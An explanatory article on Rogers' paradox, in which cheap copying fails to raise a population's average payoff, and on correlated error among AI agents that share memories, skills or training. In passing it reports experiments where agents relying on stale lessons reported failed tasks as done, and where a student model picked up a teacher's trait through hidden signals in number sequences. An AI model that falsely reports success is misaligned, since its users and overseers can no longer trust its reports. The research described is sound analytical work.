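# Rogers' paradox and correlated error in populations of agents that copy each other

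## Learning alone, copying, and what AI agents pass to each other

Rogers' paradox is a mathematical result about how behaviour spreads through populations whose members can learn how to act either by investigating the world themselves, which takes effort, or by copying somebody else. The anthropologist Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that easy copying can leave the members of such a population no better off, on average, than if nobody could copy. Related work in political philosophy, economics and machine learning deals with correlated error, the tendency of a group's members to be wrong on the same cases, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

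Researchers first studied both subjects in animals and people. The subjects are now also relevant to AI systems built on language models, because these systems store what they have learned and pass it to each other. Here, *agent* means an animal, a person, or an AI system that takes actions over several steps.

### Two ways of finding out

*Individual learning* means learning directly from the world by trial, test or observation, which takes effort or carries risk. *Copying*, which biologists call social learning, means adopting another agent's behaviour, answer or lesson without testing it against the world. In Rogers' example, a rat that tests unfamiliar food can move into new habitats but sometimes eats poison, while a rat that copies an elder's diet runs less risk but misses foods the elder never tried.

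In a hypothetical company, a hundred software agents book meetings for the staff. The calendar service has two procedures for adding participants, A and B, and only one works at any given time. Each week there is a one-in-ten chance that the provider changes which one works, without notice. If an agent uses the wrong procedure, the service accepts the booking without an error message but stores a meeting with nobody invited.

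Every agent chooses one of two procedures for the week. The one that works earns it 10 points and the other earns nothing. An agent can make a trial booking and read back what the service stored, which always gives the right answer but loses it 4 points for time and computing. Or it can copy the procedure another agent used the week before, without losing any points. Rogers' own model has the same structure. His imaginary species, the snerdwump, has two behaviours, and its environment sometimes switches between two states. Some snerdwumps give up some fitness to learn which state they are in, and the others copy the behaviour of a member of the previous generation.

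The calendar case is close to an experiment with six language models in *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For instance, the field for participants was "attendees" in one calendar version and "guests" in the other. Where the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, agents with no earlier experience completed 63% of tasks. Agents with experience from the current version completed all of them, and agents with experience from the other version completed 23%.

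When the documentation held the full answer, at most 6% of the experienced agents still searched it before acting, and 347 of 348 failed runs in that condition ended with a report that the task was done. The stored lessons were the agent's own, so the experiment is evidence about lessons going stale and only indirectly about copying. But a lesson copied from another agent can go stale in the same way, and the agent that copied it has usually seen even less of the conditions under which it held.

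### Payoff, equilibrium and collective reliability

An agent's *payoff* is what it gains from its behaviour minus what it loses by learning. In the biological models, payoff is called fitness. An agent that tests every week gets 10 − 4 = 6 points, whatever the other agents do.

How well an agent does by copying depends on whether the others have been testing or copying. Suppose all hundred agents tested last week and one of them now decides to copy. The procedure it copies worked a week ago and has a nine in ten chance of still working, so the agent can expect 9 points. Testing would earn it 6, so copying is a reasonable choice. Now suppose that all hundred have copied each other for years. The procedure they use comes from a test done long ago and is as likely to be wrong as right. Copying then earns 5 points on average, and a single agent would do better to test. Rogers explains the decline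 the same way, noting that when all learning is social, nobody monitors the environment any more.

The *equilibrium* is the mix of testing and copying, between these two extremes, at which both earn the same and no agent would gain by switching. In the example, the population reaches it when a copied procedure works six weeks in ten, because copying then earns the same 6 points as testing. This can happen without anyone calculating the mix. In Rogers' model, natural selection moves the population toward it, because snerdwumps with the more successful way of learning leave more offspring. Operators of software agents might have the same effect by dropping whatever looks like wasted expense.

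*Collective reliability* is how often the population, or a decision drawn from it, is right. It can differ from average payoff, as the equilibrium just described shows. Both kinds of agent earn 6 points there, but the ones that test are right every week, while the ones that copy are right in six weeks out of ten and make up for their mistakes in saved effort. In his appendix, Rogers sets the two payoffs equal and shows that copiers will sometimes behave inappropriately whenever copying takes less effort than learning individually. So a population can move from pure individual learning to a mixture, keep the same average payoff, and be wrong more often. Whether that matters depends on who bears the mistakes. Four weeks of empty meetings may be acceptable if we consider only the agent's budget, but the staff may be worse off.

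Much of the theory on how correlated error affects a group's decision takes the form of jury theorems. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, defines these as theorems about the probability that a majority decision between two alternatives is correct. Suppose the company lets its hundred agents vote on which procedure to use. If 60 of them are right every week, the vote is right every week. If instead all hundred are right together in six weeks out of ten and wrong together in the other four, the average agent is just as reliable, but correlated error makes the vote wrong in four weeks out of ten.

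### What AI agents copy

AI agents copy each other most directly in conversation, when one agent sees another's answer and adopts it. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Five GPT-4o agents answered multiple-choice questions separately. On the questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again in three parallel conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing those answers with the reasoning behind them.

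About 37% of answers changed even when the agent reconsidered alone, so a changed answer is not by itself a sign of copying. Of the answers that did not change in that condition, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer when the agent saw what its peers had chosen. Of these 960 switches, 349 replaced a wrong answer with the right one, 295 replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Reading the peers' reasoning made individual agents somewhat more accurate on the disputed questions, but the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was 77.35% correct, the same as when the agents reconsidered alone. The test covered one round among identical agents, and a more varied group might do better.

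AI agents also copy each other through stored lessons. A *lesson* is anything an agent stores for reuse by itself or others, such as a memory entry, a rule or a written skill. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a shared memory, a fact that one agent wrote may guide what another agent does. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes a system that pools experience across the agents of different users. Pooling helped particularly where an agent's own user had left it no relevant experience, though larger pools did not necessarily help more. However, an agent with no experience of its own is also badly placed to notice that a borrowed entry is wrong. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a mistaken lesson can shape later work, from which agents then draw new lessons with the same mistake.

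Developers now commonly use *skill* to mean a folder containing a file of written instructions and sometimes scripts. According to *@skills* (2026), agents take on a skill by copying the folder into a directory of their own. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills from tools, plans and episodic memories. A tool performs a single operation through a fixed interface. A plan serves one task and is not usually kept afterwards. An episodic memory records what happened, whereas a skill records how to do something and when the procedure applies.

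The public supply of skills is large and partly machine-written. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) examined 138,000 skill files and found explicit marks of AI generation on 14.4% of them. This is a lower bound on the generated share, because many generated files carry no mark. One contributor had supplied 17,284 of the files. A skill's origin seems to affect its quality. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the agents had generated themselves lowered them by 1.3. Ding and colleagues found almost no system that re-validates a stored procedure when it is reused. In the calendar example, a skill file that prescribes procedure A would keep circulating after the provider switched to B.

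The last channel is training. In *distillation*, developers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher to prefer owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model or closely matched ones, and it disappeared when the researchers put the same numbers in the student's prompt instead of training it on them.

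It is hardest to check what an agent has copied through this channel. An engineer can read a skill file and delete a bad line, but would find no mention of owls in a list of numbers.

### Wrong together, by copying or by common origin

Two competent agents will often give the same answer because both have found the truth. Agreement becomes a problem when they also agree on falsehoods, which can happen in two separate ways. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish opinions that causally affect each other from opinions that are merely correlated. They observe that if most people blindly follow one opinion leader, the majority is no wiser than that leader. But jurors who never influence each other can still lean the same way because something else affects all of them. Their example is sunny weather, which might put every juror in a forgiving mood.

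The calendar agents can go wrong by either route:

- One agent runs a faulty test and writes "A works" in the shared memory, and nine others adopt A from there.
- Ten agents running the same model, with no contact at all, each read the same outdated manual and conclude that A works.

The two cases look alike from outside, with ten agents giving the same wrong answer, but a remedy for one can be useless for the other. Keeping the nine agents away from the shared memory until they have run their own tests removes most of the error in the first case, but does nothing in the second, where the agents were already working separately. In the second case, the company would need different evidence or, if the fault lies in how the model reads the manual, a different model. Using different models would do little for the first case if they all trusted the same entry. A sound trial booking by each agent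 would fix both, because what the service stores depends on neither the memory nor the manual. This is *independent verification*, which means testing a claim or lesson by a route that does not share the source's errors. It uses more points than the other options, at 4 per agent per week.

Telling the two apart in practice requires a comparison group that cannot communicate. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 trading agents from four model families trade on paper accounts at live market prices for seven days, in groups of ten. Some groups had message boards or shared notes, and some were isolated.

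All fifty agents running Anthropic's Opus 5.5 bought the same semiconductor stock, TSM. These included the ten isolated agents, five of which bought it at the same price in the same second. Running the same model is enough to explain this agreement without any communication. Among agents running DeepSeek's model, the average overlap between two members' holdings was 14% in the isolated group and 30 to 40% in the four groups that could communicate. For Grok, the overlap was 8% in isolation and 20 to 44% on the three message boards. Communication might explain these increases, but each combination of model and channel had only one group, and a group can drift for other reasons.

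The evidence that agents copy each other is stronger for wording than for trades. A queue outside the agents' control set their start times each morning, which determined whose posts each agent could read. Seeing a groupmate's post made an agent about 7 percentage points more likely to reuse an eight-word phrase from it. Fayaz and colleagues found no such effect on the same morning's trades, although in case studies, trading rules spread through groups over several days. Communication does not always make agents' choices more similar. In the Grok group with shared notes, at least five agents wrote that their peers' stocks were crowded or that they would not copy, and the overlap in the group's stocks stayed close to the level among isolated agents.

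Different models with shared origins can also have correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. The two often chose the same wrong answer, and more often if they shared a developer or an architecture. Two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not solve the problem by themselves. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that an OpenAI model and several Claude models shared some confident wrong answers. On six of 46 hard science questions, all four models tested were wrong. The sample is too small to be strong evidence, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement between two companies' models as proof.

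Training on another model's outputs blurs the distinction between copying an error and sharing it through a common origin. The student model copies the error once, during training, and every agent that runs the student then has it. Separating those agents while they work doesn't help, because they already share the error when they start.

Copying can still be sensible for the agent that does it. In the calendar example, the first copier expects 9 points from copying, where testing would bring 6. The problem arises as others follow. In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) explain that copied information lags behind the world, but individual learners have a reason to switch to copying because it takes less effort. Each one that switches leaves the population with less timely information to copy. When does sharing make a group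 right less often, even though each act of copying looks sensible?

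## Rogers' paradox: why cheap copying need not help the population

Rogers reached one answer while trying to settle a dispute about sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of natural selection. Critics of sociobiology held that biology constrains human culture too weakly for models of genetic evolution to explain much of what people do. Sociobiologists replied that if behaviour learned from others tended to lower fitness, natural selection would have changed or eliminated the capacity for culture. They inferred that behaviour should tend to raise fitness whether or not people learn it from each other, in which case scientists could ignore how culture spreads.

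Both sides were making claims about culture or evolution in general. A single counterexample can refute a general claim, and Rogers saw that the counterexample could be imaginary. He used an imaginary creature called the snerdwump, a name he took from Henry Harpending, an earlier co-author. A snerdwump that copies imitates a random member of the previous generation, its "cultural parent". It can't tell whether the parent is doing well, and it can't improve on what it copies.

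### The argument in words

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Individual learning pays the same however many others copy.
2. When copiers are rare, copying pays more than individual learning, because nearly every cultural parent has just investigated the environment.
3. When everyone copies, copying pays less than individual learning, because nobody is watching the environment.
4. Whichever way of learning pays more becomes more common.

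So copiers multiply until copiers and individual learners do equally well. Copying doesn't change how well individual learners do, so everyone, including the copiers, now does only as well as they would have if copying had never appeared.

Rogers points out that this conclusion doesn't require a particular formula, only that the copiers' payoff falls steadily from above the individual learners' payoff to below it as copying becomes more common. *Why does individual learning endure when crowds are wiser?* (2020) traces the result to the fact that the payoff of individual learning doesn't depend on how common it is. Biologists call the result a paradox because it conflicts with the common belief that culture raises fitness, though Rendell, Fogarty and Laland note in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (2009) that it contains no contradiction.

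### The derivation

A formula is still useful for working out how many agents end up copying and how often they are wrong. Let *w* be a snerdwump's baseline fitness. The right behaviour adds *b* and the wrong behaviour subtracts *b*, so a snerdwump that guesses gets *w* on average. In each generation, the environment reshuffles with probability *u*. It is then equally likely to be in either state, so it switches with probability *u*/2.

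Individual learning always finds the right behaviour but uses up a fraction *c* of the benefit. An individual learner's payoff is

w + b(1 − c)

A copier's payoff depends on how old its information is. Let *p* be the share of copiers in the population. With probability 1 − p, the copier's parent was an individual learner, and the information is one generation old. With probability p, the parent was also a copier, and the same probabilities apply to that parent's own parent. The chance that the information is *t* generations old is therefore pᵗ⁻¹(1 − p).

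If the environment has not reshuffled in those t generations, which has probability (1 − u)ᵗ, the information is worth the full b. After a reshuffle it is worth nothing, because the old behaviour is then right only half the time, like a guess. Adding up over all possible ages gives an expected gain of

b(1 − p)(1 − u)[1 + p(1 − u) + p²(1 − u)² + …]

The bracket is a geometric series, which sums to 1/(1 − p(1 − u)). If copying also uses up a fraction *s* of the benefit, a copier's payoff is

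w + b(1 − s)(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

To find the equilibrium, set the two payoffs equal and cancel w and b:

(1 − s)(1 − p)(1 − u) = (1 − c)(1 − p(1 − u))

Since 1 − p(1 − u) is the same as u + (1 − p)(1 − u), collecting the terms that contain 1 − p leaves

(c − s)(1 − p)(1 − u) = (1 − c)u

and therefore

p = 1 − (1 − c)u / ((1 − u)(c − s))

This mixture exists only if (1 − u)(1 − s) is greater than 1 − c, that is, if the first copier does better than the individual learners around it; otherwise nobody copies.

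### A worked example

Suppose b = 1, c = 0.3, s = 0 and u = 0.05, with payoffs measured as gains over w. Individual learning then uses up 30% of the benefit, copying uses up none, and the environment switches once in 40 generations on average. The formula gives p = 1 − 0.035/0.285, so about 88% of the population copies at equilibrium.

| Share who copy | Gain from individual learning | Gain from copying | Average gain | Share behaving correctly |
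|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.95 (for the first copier) | 0.70 | 100% |
| 62% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 96% |
| 88% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 87% |
| 95% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 76% |

The average payoff rises as copying spreads, then falls back to 0.70 by the time 88% copy. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, found the same pattern in a simulation with the same values of c and u. The 4,000 simulated people could find out facts for themselves or ask an AI model trained on what people had written. Their average payoff rose after the model was introduced, while most of them were still finding out facts for themselves, and fell back to 0.70 as copied answers made up more of the training text.

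Collins and colleagues also added an AI system to a simulated population. The system matched the population's average knowledge, and consulting it carried no penalty. Adding it did not change the average at equilibrium, even when they increased the penalty for copying other people to make the AI system relatively more attractive. Both simulations used simple rules and involved no real users.

The same formula applies to the calendar agents, with w and b both equal to 5 points, c equal to 0.8 (4 points out of 5) and u equal to 0.2 (twice the weekly chance of a switch). At equilibrium, about 94 of the hundred agents copy, and about five in eight bookings reach the people invited.

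### What a planner would choose

If someone could set the share of copiers, the average gain in the worked example would be highest at about 62% copiers, where it is 0.81. More generally, when copying is free, the average gain is highest where 1 − p(1 − u) equals the square root of u/c, but the population settles where that expression equals u/c.

The planner's mixture doesn't last if agents can choose how to learn. Copiers gain 0.88 in it and individual learners 0.70, so an individual learner that switches is 0.18 better off. Its switch makes everyone else's information slightly older, but that loss falls on the others. The paradox therefore depends on free choice, and copying would raise the average here if somebody limited it. A fee of about 0.18 on each act of copying would do this by removing the copiers' advantage at the 62% mixture. If the planner shared the proceeds equally, the average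 would stay at 0.81.

Other models have a similar gap between the planner's optimum and the equilibrium, including one in which the paradox disappears. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* (Nakayama, Hisakado and Mori, 2017) models agents looking for a slot machine's one good arm, which sometimes turns bad. Each agent chooses the mix of searching and copying that is best for itself. At equilibrium they do better than agents that only search, partly because they copy only from others who know the good arm, which snerdwumps can't do. Yet whenever copying is worthwhile at all, they copy more than would be best for the group.

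Pérez Velilla and Smaldino (2026), in *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning*, let agents choose whom to copy by group membership, which can make copying more accurate than individual learning. When they also assumed that copying reduces an agent's payoff more as more agents do it, the population settled at a share of copiers well above the one that maximizes average payoff, and the average payoff fell back to that of individual learning. The tendency to copy too much may be more robust than the exact equality in Rogers' model.

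### The same payoff, more mistakes

Before copying appeared, every snerdwump in the example behaved correctly. At equilibrium 13% don't, but the average payoff is still 0.70, so tracking that average alone would not reveal the change. The 13% follows from the payoffs. If a copier is right with probability *x*, its expected gain is x − (1 − x), or 2x − 1. At equilibrium this equals 0.70, so x = 0.85. Individual learners are always right, so the population is right 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.85 of the time, or about 87%.

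Rogers measured this with the correlation between behaviour and environment, which at equilibrium is

r = (1 − c) / ((1 − u)(1 − s))

In the example r is about 0.74. A theory that ignored copying and predicted that every snerdwump would behave correctly would account for r², or 54%, of the variation in behaviour. Rogers offered this as a reply to both sides of the dispute, since biology constrains the culture of snerdwumps but much of their behaviour depends on who copied whom. Other values of c, u and s could bring r close to 0 or 1.

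How unreliable copiers become depends on how often outdated information is still right. A snerdwump with outdated information is right half the time, since there are only two states. In Le's AI model, a fact that changes takes a new value, so the old answer is wrong. Both models have the same payoff at equilibrium, and their populations need the same share of fresh information, about 12%, but answers in Le's model are right only 70% of the time.

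The results of both models depend strongly on c, the cost of individual learning. If copying has no cost, a snerdwump that copies is wrong with probability c/2 at equilibrium, whatever the rate of environmental change. Lowering c therefore makes copiers more reliable, even though they never test anything themselves. If c falls from 0.3 to 0.15, copiers are right 92.5% of the time instead of 85%, their share of the population drops from 88% to 70%, and the average gain rises from 0.70 to 0.85.

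### Why the mistakes come together

The 13% is an average over time, and the mistakes are very unevenly spread. Suppose the environment has been stable for so long that nearly everyone behaves correctly, and then it switches. The individual learners adjust at once, but every copier imitates someone who lived before the switch, so 88% of the population makes the same mistake in the same generation.

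Recovery is slow, because in the next generation a copier is right only if its parent was an individual learner. The share in error falls from 88% to 77%, 68%, 59% and 52% before dropping below half in the sixth generation, so a majority vote would be wrong for five generations in a row. If a hundred agents were each wrong 13% of the time, independently of one another, the majority would almost never be wrong. In the planner's mixture, with 62% copying, the majority would be wrong for only one generation after a switch.

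*Model 18*, a teaching simulation of Rogers' model with 10,000 agents, shows this cycle. After each change, all copiers are wrong and individual learners have the advantage. As the new behaviour spreads, copying becomes attractive again. The share of copiers fluctuates around 80%, and the average payoff fluctuates with it, sometimes above the payoff of individual learning and often below. *Conformity and Group Performance* reports a similar effect in an experiment with people. A minority opinion was more likely to be wrong than right while the game was stable, but more than 60% likely to be right just after the game changed, because the majority's knowledge was out of date.

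### How much depends on each premise

At equilibrium everyone earns what an individual learner earns, so copying would raise the average if it made individual learning more rewarding. *Cultural evolution with uncertain provision of learning resources* examines populations in which individual learners compete for what they need in order to learn, so copiers leave more for the rest. In the calendar example, trial bookings might run on a shared test server that is slow when all hundred agents use it. If an agent lost only 2 points by testing when few others were testing, both ways of learning would earn 8 points at equilibrium instead of 6. Copying can also lower the average. Collins and colleagues consider the possibility that people who rely on an AI system become worse at learning for themselves. If that made individual learning less rewarding, the average would settle below where it started.

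The strict form of the paradox, in which nobody is better off, also requires individual learning to cost everyone the same. Le drew each person's cost uniformly from between 0 and 0.6, which keeps the mean at 0.3, and assumed that the AI model wrote 30% of the text itself. The average payoff then settled at 0.84, compared with 0.70 without the AI model. The gains went to the people with the highest learning costs, while those who kept learning individually were no better off than before.

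The paradox disappears if the environment never changes. In *Model 18*, copying then takes over almost completely, and the average payoff rises well above that of individual learning. But even a little change brings the paradox back in the long run. If u is 0.01 instead of 0.05 in the worked example, about 98% of the population copies, the average gain is still 0.70, and copiers are still right 85% of the time. The population as a whole is slightly less reliable, at 85% instead of 87%, because slower change leads more of it to copy. Rogers calculated that for 90% of a population to copy and r still to be 0.9, the environment would have to switch only once in 162 generations, which is nearly 4,700 years for humans.

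Imperfect copying can lose information even in a world that never changes. Le shows that some people must then keep finding things out to replace what is lost. With c again at 0.3, if the model lost 5% of facts each time it copied them, about 10% of the training text would have to come from people who had found out the facts for themselves.

Some direct evidence supports Rogers' assumption that copied knowledge goes stale. Le trained successive generations of a small language model on statements about which city each of 2,000 fictional people lived in. Part of the text was up to date, and the previous model had generated the rest. When nobody moved, the models gave no outdated answers. When 40% of the people moved between generations and 30% of the text was up to date, models that continued from their predecessor's weights named an outdated city for 21% of the people. For models trained only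 on up-to-date text, the figure was at most 3%. Because the experiment fixed the share of up-to-date text in advance, it does not test whether real users would drift toward the equilibrium.

Copying might also take some effort, s. If s is 0.1 in the worked example, the share of copiers falls to 82% and the population behaves correctly 91% of the time, while the average gain stays at 0.70. Above an s of about 0.26, nobody copies and everyone behaves correctly. So at equilibrium, raising s makes the population more reliable without lowering its average gain. A higher s does reduce the temporary gain while copying is still spreading.

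The most important premise for applying the model to software is that agents shift toward whichever way of learning gains them more. If a company fixes how its agents learn, they need not end up at the equilibrium, so the paradox need not apply and their average gain could be higher or lower than at equilibrium. The mix could be near the planner's optimum, or the company might make 95% of the agents copy to save on testing, which lowers the average gain to 0.50 in the worked example.

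Rogers' result also depends on his assumption that behaviours spread much faster than the share of copiers changes. Franz and Nunn (2009), in *Rapid evolution of social learning*, dropped this assumption and simulated both changing together. For many parameter settings, the average payoff rose above that of individual learning, by up to 120%. This happened partly because copiers can multiply while the environment is stable, when copying works well, and give way to individual learners after it changes.

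However, this gain depends on how one averages the payoffs. In Franz and Nunn's equations, a strategy's share is multiplied each generation by the ratio of its payoff to the population's average. If individual learners neither die out nor take over, the product of their ratios must stay near one over the long run, so the population's compound growth rate is still about the same as theirs. The gain appears when one adds payoffs instead of multiplying them. Adding is appropriate for a company that counts points each week, but not for a biological population, because its growth compounds over generations.

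The outcome also depends on whom copiers can imitate. Rogers' copiers choose from the whole population. Rendell and colleagues placed 6,400 simulated individuals on a grid and had copiers imitate one of their eight neighbours. In some settings copying raised the average, but in others it spread even while pushing the average below that of individual learning, a worse result than the original paradox. The course notes *Does Culture Evolve?* explain that copiers do best where they border on individual learners, who supply them with information they need not gather themselves. Presumably copiers at these borders can keep spreading while those behind them have only each other to imitate.

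### What Rogers did not claim

Rogers thought human culture was adaptive, noting that it let humans live far outside the habitats of their primate ancestors. He argued that natural selection and copying that takes little effort are not enough to explain this, so the explanation must lie in some feature that the model's snerdwumps lack. He also warned that the model is probably a poor guide to social behaviour, where success depends on what others do, and that conclusions drawn from its specific formulas deserve some scepticism.

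He named four features that the model leaves out. Successful snerdwumps are no more likely than others to be copied, and copiers do not prefer behaviours that raise fitness. Snerdwumps do not improve copied behaviours through individual learning, so knowledge decays over the generations instead of accumulating. They also do not consider the quality of the available information when choosing how to learn. A critical copier does, because it tests for itself only after a copied behaviour has proved unsatisfactory.

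## Conditions under which copying does raise the average

In *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?*, Boyd and Richerson (1995) explained in general terms when Rogers' result fails. The paradox holds if copying only spares the copier the effort of learning, but the average payoff rises if copying also makes individual learning easier or more accurate.

At equilibrium, every agent earns what an individual learner earns, so copying raises the average only if it improves the payoff of individual learning. A calendar agent that copies saves itself 4 points, but this doesn't raise the average, because the next agent's trial booking takes as many points as before and is no more likely to succeed.

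### Testing only when it is easy

The snerdwumps in Rogers' model either always copy or always learn for themselves. An agent that can do both could learn for itself only when that is easy. *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning* (Ehn and Laland, 2012) describes Boyd and Richerson's version of this, in which each individual learns for itself, acts on the evidence if it judges it good enough, and otherwise copies somebody else. According to Becoming Human's *cumulative culture*, natural selection can then produce a population that copies most of the time and still has a higher average fitness than one that never copies.

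For example, suppose a trial booking loses a calendar agent 1 point in a quiet week and 7 in a busy one, and a random half of the agents have a quiet week at any time. The average loss is still 4 points, so an agent that always tests still earns 6.

If every agent tests in its quiet weeks and copies in its busy ones, and half the population is testing each week, a copied procedure works five times in six. Agents earn 9 points in a quiet week and about 8.3 in a busy one, or 8.7 on average. No agent would gain by switching, because testing in a busy week would earn only 3 points, and copying in a quiet week would earn about 8.3 instead of 9.

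The average is higher because the agents still test, but only when testing takes little effort. However, they are right about 92% of the time, compared with 100% if everyone always tested. Kameda and Nakanishi also studied agents that switch between copying and learning for themselves, and ran an experiment with people on the same question.

### Critical copying

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a different way of combining the two. In *critical copying*, an agent copies first, and learns individually only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. If copying succeeds with probability ps and individual learning with probability pi, a critical copier succeeds with probability

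1 − (1 − ps)(1 − pi)

because it fails only when both attempts fail. If copying works 70% of the time and individual learning 60%, critical copying works 88% of the time.

The probability that copying gives an agent a working procedure, ps, depends on how well the other agents are doing. Suppose the calendar service has many possible procedures instead of two, so that an outdated procedure never becomes right again. An agent still loses 4 points on each trial but finds the working procedure only six times in ten. A booking that fails now produces an error message. An agent that only uses trials earns 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2 points.

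If everyone copies critically, let q be the share of agents that end the week with a working procedure. There is a one-in-ten chance that the provider has changed the procedure since last week, so ps is 0.9q, and

q = 1 − (1 − 0.9q)(1 − 0.6)

This gives a q of about 0.94 and a ps of about 0.84. Agents need a trial in only 16% of weeks, and they earn 8.75 points on average. An agent in the same population that copied without ever testing would earn 8.4, so agents have no reason to stop testing.

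The population also recovers quickly from a change. When the provider changes the procedure, every copied procedure fails, every agent sees the error message, and 60% of them find the new procedure in the same week. A week later, 84% have it. In the worked example of Rogers' model, by contrast, 88% of the population was wrong after a switch, and the majority stayed wrong for five generations.

Enquist and colleagues found that critical copying always does better than pure copying and typically better than pure individual learning. Once it is common, the other strategies cannot invade unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very often, or copying carries a much larger fitness penalty than individual learning. The success rate of individual learning has little effect on whether they can invade.

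Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, had already analysed a similar strategy. Their copiers observe n members of the previous generation, copy a useful skill if any of them has it, and otherwise try to learn it alone. Individual learning succeeds with probability δ at a cost of C_I, copying costs C_S, and the skill is worth D. The environment changes with probability γ, and the ability to copy has a fixed cost of K. Copiers do better than individual learners, whatever the mix of the two, if

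(1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ)(1 − γ)[D(1 − δ) + C_I − C_S] > K

The factors before the square bracket give the chance that at least one of the n had learned the skill and that it is still useful. Inside the bracket, C_I − C_S is the saving in learning costs, and D(1 − δ) is the gain from being more likely to acquire the skill. With the numbers from the calendar example and C_S = 0, each is worth 4 points. So copying can be well worthwhile even for an agent that isn't trying to save effort.

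### Recognising a bad copy

Critical copying works only if an agent can tell that what it copied is wrong. In the example, the agent learns this from the error message without running a test. The original calendar service gives no error message, so an agent would have to run the 4-point test that copying was supposed to avoid.

Suppose that checking a copied procedure lowers an agent's payoff by v points. Checking helps only in the 16% of weeks when the copy is bad, and the trial that follows then brings an average net gain of 2 points, so checking is worth only about 0.31 points a week to the agent. If v is higher than that, some agents will stop checking, and bad copies will become more common until checking is worthwhile again. At that point the average payoff is 10 − 5v. The average falls from 8.75 to 5 when v is 1, and to 2 when v is 1.6. Trials alone would also give an average of 2,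 so the paradox returns. Unreliable checks would reduce the gain further.

The formula also holds only if the two attempts fail independently. Individual learning must succeed as often in the cases where copying failed as it does overall, and those cases may be unusually hard. If copying works 70% of the time and individual learning 60%, but individual learning fails whenever copying does, then critical copying works 70% of the time instead of 88%. This seems a real risk for AI agents that copy from others running the same model, since whatever misled the first agent may well mislead the second.

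### Learning alone first

An agent can also learn alone first and copy only if that fails, which biologists call conditional social learning. The success formula is the same, because the agent still fails only when both attempts fail. But individual learning uses up points, and the agent now does it every time. In the calendar example with error messages, a population that did this would also be right 94% of the time, but would earn only 5.4 points on average, compared with 8.75 when agents copy first.

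Rendell and colleagues found conditions that favour learning alone first and copying only if that fails. In their model, a nearly right behaviour earns part of the full payoff. A critical copier that rejects such a behaviour and then fails to learn a better one ends up with a random behaviour. An agent that tries to learn alone first and fails ends up with a copied behaviour, which is usually closer to the right one than a random behaviour is.

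Copying first also does worse where the right behaviour varies from place to place. Copied behaviour is then often wrong for the copier's location, so critical copiers have to learn individually as well. Rendell and colleagues found that critical copying typically took over only once the cost of individual learning was around ten times that of copying.

In some of their simulations, pure copying did better than either combination. This happened when individual learning took a lot of effort and was unreliable, and there were only ten possible behaviours, so that even a wrong one was often fairly good. They suggest that decorating pottery and weaving rugs may be like this, because many existing designs are good enough to copy.

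### Copying in spatially structured populations

Limits on who can copy whom do not reliably solve the paradox and can make it worse. In Rendell and colleagues' grid model, copying could spread even while it lowered average fitness. To find the cause, they varied separately whom individuals could copy and where their offspring could settle.

When individuals copied only their neighbours but offspring could settle anywhere, the results were the same as in an unstructured population. When offspring had to settle next to their parents but individuals could copy anyone, copying sometimes took over almost completely, and it did so under a wider range of conditions when individuals copied only their neighbours. Copying therefore took over mainly because strategies had to compete with their neighbours.

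This also explains why individual learners could not recover their numbers. When a mutation produced an individual learner among copiers, its neighbours copied its up-to-date behaviour without the penalty for learning it individually, so they had more offspring than it did. In a version of the model where survival depended on payoff, copying sometimes spread until the population died out.

Rendell and colleagues found that pure copying raised the average in a local population when there were only ten possible behaviours, individual learning cost at least about half the maximum payoff, and the young started out with their parents' behaviour. Successful parents have more offspring, so this inheritance gave copiers better behaviour to copy. When the young started out with a random behaviour instead, the gain disappeared.

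Critical copying was much less sensitive to these conditions. It spread and raised the average where the right behaviour was the same everywhere, whether or not copying was local. Pure copying stayed as rare as mutation allowed.

### When knowledge accumulates

In the models so far, an agent can copy a behaviour in a single step. Ehn and Laland modelled knowledge that builds up in steps, each depending on the one before. For example, a sharp stone makes a simple axe, and adding a handle makes the axe better but harder to copy in full. Ehn and Laland found that pure copying still produced Rogers' paradox, and that critical copying no longer reliably solved it.

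If every improvement is worth the same, an agent never has reason to be satisfied with what it copied. Natural selection then replaces critical copying with a strategy of copying first and always trying to improve on the result, and this strategy raises the average.

If each improvement is worth less than the one before, critical copying can survive, but it raises the average only if agents have high standards. Agents satisfied with a basic solution stop there, so fewer of them discover anything better for others to copy. In one example, an agent did best for itself by accepting anything with at least three improvements, while the group would have done best with a standard of six. An agent that continued past three would lose more from the extra effort than it gained from the improvements, but others could copy the result. The same might happen with AI agents' skill files if each agent stops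 improving a skill as soon as it works.

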